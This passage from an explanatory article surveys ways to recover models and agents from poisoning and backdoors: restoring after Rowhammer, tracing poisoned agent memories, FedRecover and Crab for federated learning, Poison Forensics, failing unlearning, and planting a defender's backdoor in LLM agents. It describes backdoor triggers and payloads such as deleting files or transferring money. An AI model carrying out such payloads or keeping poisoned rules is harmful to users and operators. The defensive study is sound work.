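Restarting the model's program may not remove the backdoor. If the flipped bits are in the copy of the model file that the operating system keeps in memory, the restarted program could load them again, so the operator needs to clear that copy or restart the machine. Qi and colleagues' attack could also return, because it changes the weights as the model file loads. The operator has to remove the malicious program before restarting the model.

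An attacker who used Rowhammer may come back with a ready-made map of the machine's vulnerable memory cells, so the operator should also move the model to another machine.

Systems that update their weights while in use are harder to restore. The newest weights may exist only in memory, so the operator must either lose what the system has learned since the last save or risk saving the attacker's changes in a new checkpoint.

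### Memories that came from a poisoned one

An operator can restore an agent's memory from an earlier snapshot, but this loses everything useful the agent has stored since. Suppose an agent writes 40 entries a day and stored a malicious rule three days ago. Restoring the snapshot from just before that deletes 120 entries. If five later entries derive from the malicious one, deleting only the original and those five would keep the other 114. Deleting only the original would leave five entries that may still carry the rule.

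To find those five, the operator needs a record of what the agent had retrieved when it wrote each entry. MemLineage's graph is one such record, but the operator has to decide what counts as influence. If an agent retrieves ten memories for a task and uses one, treating all ten as sources would flag many harmless entries. Counting only the memories that the new entry visibly resembles could miss a rule that the agent has reworded.

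Skills are harder to trace, because an agent condenses the records of many tasks into one text. An operator who knows which tasks were malicious could restore the skill's earlier version and have the agent revise it again using only the other tasks. The operator also has to remove the source of the poisoning, since some of Leong's models found the malicious document again without their memories. A rollback also can't recall emails the agent has already sent.

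### Replaying the training without the attackers

The surest way to remove a learned backdoor is to retrain the model without the poison. In federated learning, every honest participant would have to repeat its work, often on a phone or another small device. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that moves most of this work to the server. The server restarts from the initial model, so it doesn't need to know when the attack began, but it must already have identified the attackers.

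During the original training, the server saves the shared model and every participant's update in each round. Once it has identified the attackers, it drops them and replays the training round by round. It can't reuse the honest updates unchanged, because the participants calculated them for a model that the attackers had already influenced. When Cao and colleagues tried reusing them, the resulting models did little better than random guessing.

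FedRecover instead estimates what each honest participant would have sent if it had received the recovered model:

estimated update = old update + H × (recovered model − old model)

H is the Hessian, which describes how a participant's gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has one weight, which was 2.0 in the old model and is 1.5 in the recovered one. If the participant's old update was 0.6 and H is 0.4, the estimated update is 0.6 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.4. In a real network, H has an entry for every pair of weights and is far too large to store, so the server approximates its effect from how the participant's true updates differed from the old ones in a few earlier rounds.

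Errors in these estimates can build up, so the participants still calculate their true updates in some rounds. In the experiments, they did this in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. A participant also had to do so whenever its estimate contained an unusually large number. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires about 222 true updates per participant, 89% fewer than calculating one every round.

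In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of the 100 participants were malicious and the backdoor worked every time. After recovery with FedRecover, the backdoor worked on 1% of triggered images, and the model got 7% of ordinary images wrong. Full retraining gave the same results, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the participants.

The server may also miss some attackers, who can then send more poisoned updates whenever it requests true ones. In tests of an attack that lowers accuracy, FedRecover did about as well as full retraining unless the server used plain averaging and missed at least 40% of the attackers. In a backdoor test on handwritten digits, the missed attackers scaled up their updates to make up for the attackers the server had removed, but the attack success rate stayed low.

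The server needs a lot of storage for this. The experiments used up to 200 gigabytes, and Cao and colleagues estimate that a service with a million participants, each active in 100 rounds, would need about 100 terabytes. That estimate is for ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights. By the same arithmetic, a model with a billion 32-bit weights would need about 400 petabytes.

The saved updates are a privacy risk too, because they can reveal information about participants' data. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to networks without a central server. Each participant splits its updates into shares that reveal nothing individually, and the participants combine enough shares to calculate the recovered model.

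### Storing less and going back less far

In *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) present Crab, a method that needs less storage than FedRecover. It saves the rounds in which the model changed most and, from those rounds, the updates that best matched the overall change. In their tests, it kept 60% of the rounds and 70% of the participants in each, or about 42% of what FedRecover would store.

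Crab also chooses a rollback point. For every saved model, the server estimates how much the attackers had influenced training by then. It restarts from the latest model for which this influence is below a set fraction, normally 30%, of the honest participants' influence. The starting point may therefore be slightly poisoned. The honest participants then train again, and the server combines their new updates with the saved ones:

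corrected update = length of old update × direction of new update

The rollback preserved little of the original training in these experiments. Training lasted 40 rounds, and Crab went back to round 5, 6 or 7 when a small share of the 20 participants were malicious, and to round 2 or 3 when half were. With half malicious, the backdoor attack had reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to 46.69%. Crab raised it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for full retraining. The attack success rate fell to around 10%, about what a clean model would score, because roughly a tenth of the test images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the recovered model classified only 46.61% of images correctly.

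Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on how far the recovered weights can be from those of a retrained model. But the limit grows with the number of rounds. A small distance also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because OneFlip can plant one by changing a single weight.

Shaaban and colleagues avoid a long rollback by checking for attackers at the end of every ten-round window. If the server finds any, it excludes them and rebuilds only that window, using the same kind of estimate as FedRecover. Participants calculate true updates in the first two and last two rounds of the window, and in every third round.

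With 15% of participants malicious, recovery took about 0.8 minutes, compared with just over three minutes for full retraining. With 35% malicious, the time saved ranged from 20% to 74%, depending on when the attack began. The reported times show at most a fourfold reduction, compared with the 20-fold reduction in computation claimed in the paper's abstract. The participants themselves saved only 11% to 38% of their rounds.

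Accuracy on handwritten digits returned to about 90%, but the attacks in these tests added noise to updates or flipped labels. The researchers also judged recovery by accuracy, not by whether a trigger still worked. The scheme depends on quick detection, too. If the server accepts a window as clean and detects the attack only three days later, rebuilding the current window won't remove what the model learned in the earlier one.

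### Tracing the poison and unlearning it

A company that trains on its own stored data has no list of malicious participants to remove. It may know of only one incident, such as a malicious file that its malware detector missed, and must work out which training examples caused the error.

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces a model's mistake back to the poisoned training examples that caused it. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then tests whether the model would still make the mistake without a particular group. If it would, that group is probably not the cause, and the method sets it aside. It then divides the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeats the test until only the likely poison is left. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned,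 and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

Missing 3.2% of 250 poisoned examples would leave eight. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor, but Sun and colleagues' attack on a code assistant sometimes worked with nine. Tracing also requires the operator to have kept the training data and the input that triggered the failure. If the attacker used the backdoor only once and nobody noticed, the operator has no known failure to trace.

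An operator who has found the poisoned examples can try to remove their influence through machine unlearning. Retraining without them works if the list is complete, but approximate methods only have to bring the model close to a retrained one. Li and colleagues, in their account of PDLRecover, give a common standard for closeness, which requires the two models' answers to differ by less than a chosen error on every input in the dataset. A backdoored model could meet that standard if no input in the dataset contains the trigger, because its answers to those inputs would be nearly the same as a clean model's.

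In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

Approximate unlearning sometimes works. It did in Song and colleagues' experiments, but the attacker there had designed the backdoor to disappear when the operator deleted the poisoned examples. An operator who uses approximate unlearning should test the resulting model with the trigger, if they know it, because deleting the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

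### Removing a backdoor without a clean checkpoint

If every saved checkpoint is suspect, the operator can try to train the backdoor out of the current model. Cao and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning on clean handwritten digits and needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover. Accuracy was much worse when the mix of digits differed from that in the original training data. A high learning rate may help, as it did in experiments by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues on image data that drifted over time.

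*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor.

The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. The triggers included the user's location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

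The defender shouldn't stop there, because some of the original backdoors survived fully or in part. In other cases, the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's payload, so a defender should choose a harmless payload. Huang and colleagues give figures of 19 for these rerouted backdoors, 10 for those that partly survived and 15 for those that fully survived. These add up to 44, so they are presumably percentages.

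Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger removed nearly all the survivors. The researchers tried two ways of doing this:

| What the agent learned to do when it saw the defender's trigger | Models in which the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| Carry out the user's task without mentioning the trigger | 21 of 22 |
| Say that it had recognised the trigger, refuse the harmful action and carry out the task | 14 of 18 |

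When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. After the agent was trained to ignore the defender's trigger, 19 of the 21 original backdoors worked less than 5% of the time.

These results are promising, but they come from one fairly small model and one test environment. The planted backdoors also made the agent announce that it had detected a trigger, using the same phrase for all triggers of one type. An original backdoor never survived intact when the defender's trigger was of the same type, possibly in part because the two shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement. The researchers could also check whether the defense had worked because they knew the original trigger. An operator who doesn't know it can't check, and even a 4% attack success rate is dangerous if the payload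 transfers money.

A system that keeps learning can also pick up a new backdoor after the operator removes the old one. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by cleaning the data for each new task. Their image classifier uses a fixed pre-trained network to turn each image into a list of features, then splits the images in each class into two groups based on how similar their features are. Images that share a trigger tend to be unusually alike, so the system normally treats the more compact group as suspicious.

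A group of harmless images can also be compact, for instance if many of the photographs show the same kind of car. The system therefore trains on the other images first, then relabels the suspicious ones and keeps those whose gradients agree with those of the clean data. Lin and colleagues call this selective recovery, but it only recovers usable training images and does not repair a model that already has a backdoor.

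Their system adds a separate module for each task and freezes it after training so that later tasks can't overwrite it. Lin and colleagues point out that freezing also preserves any backdoor the module has learned. But freezing could make rollback easier if the operator can tell which module is infected, because the operator could then retrain or discard that module without losing what the system has learned from its other tasks.
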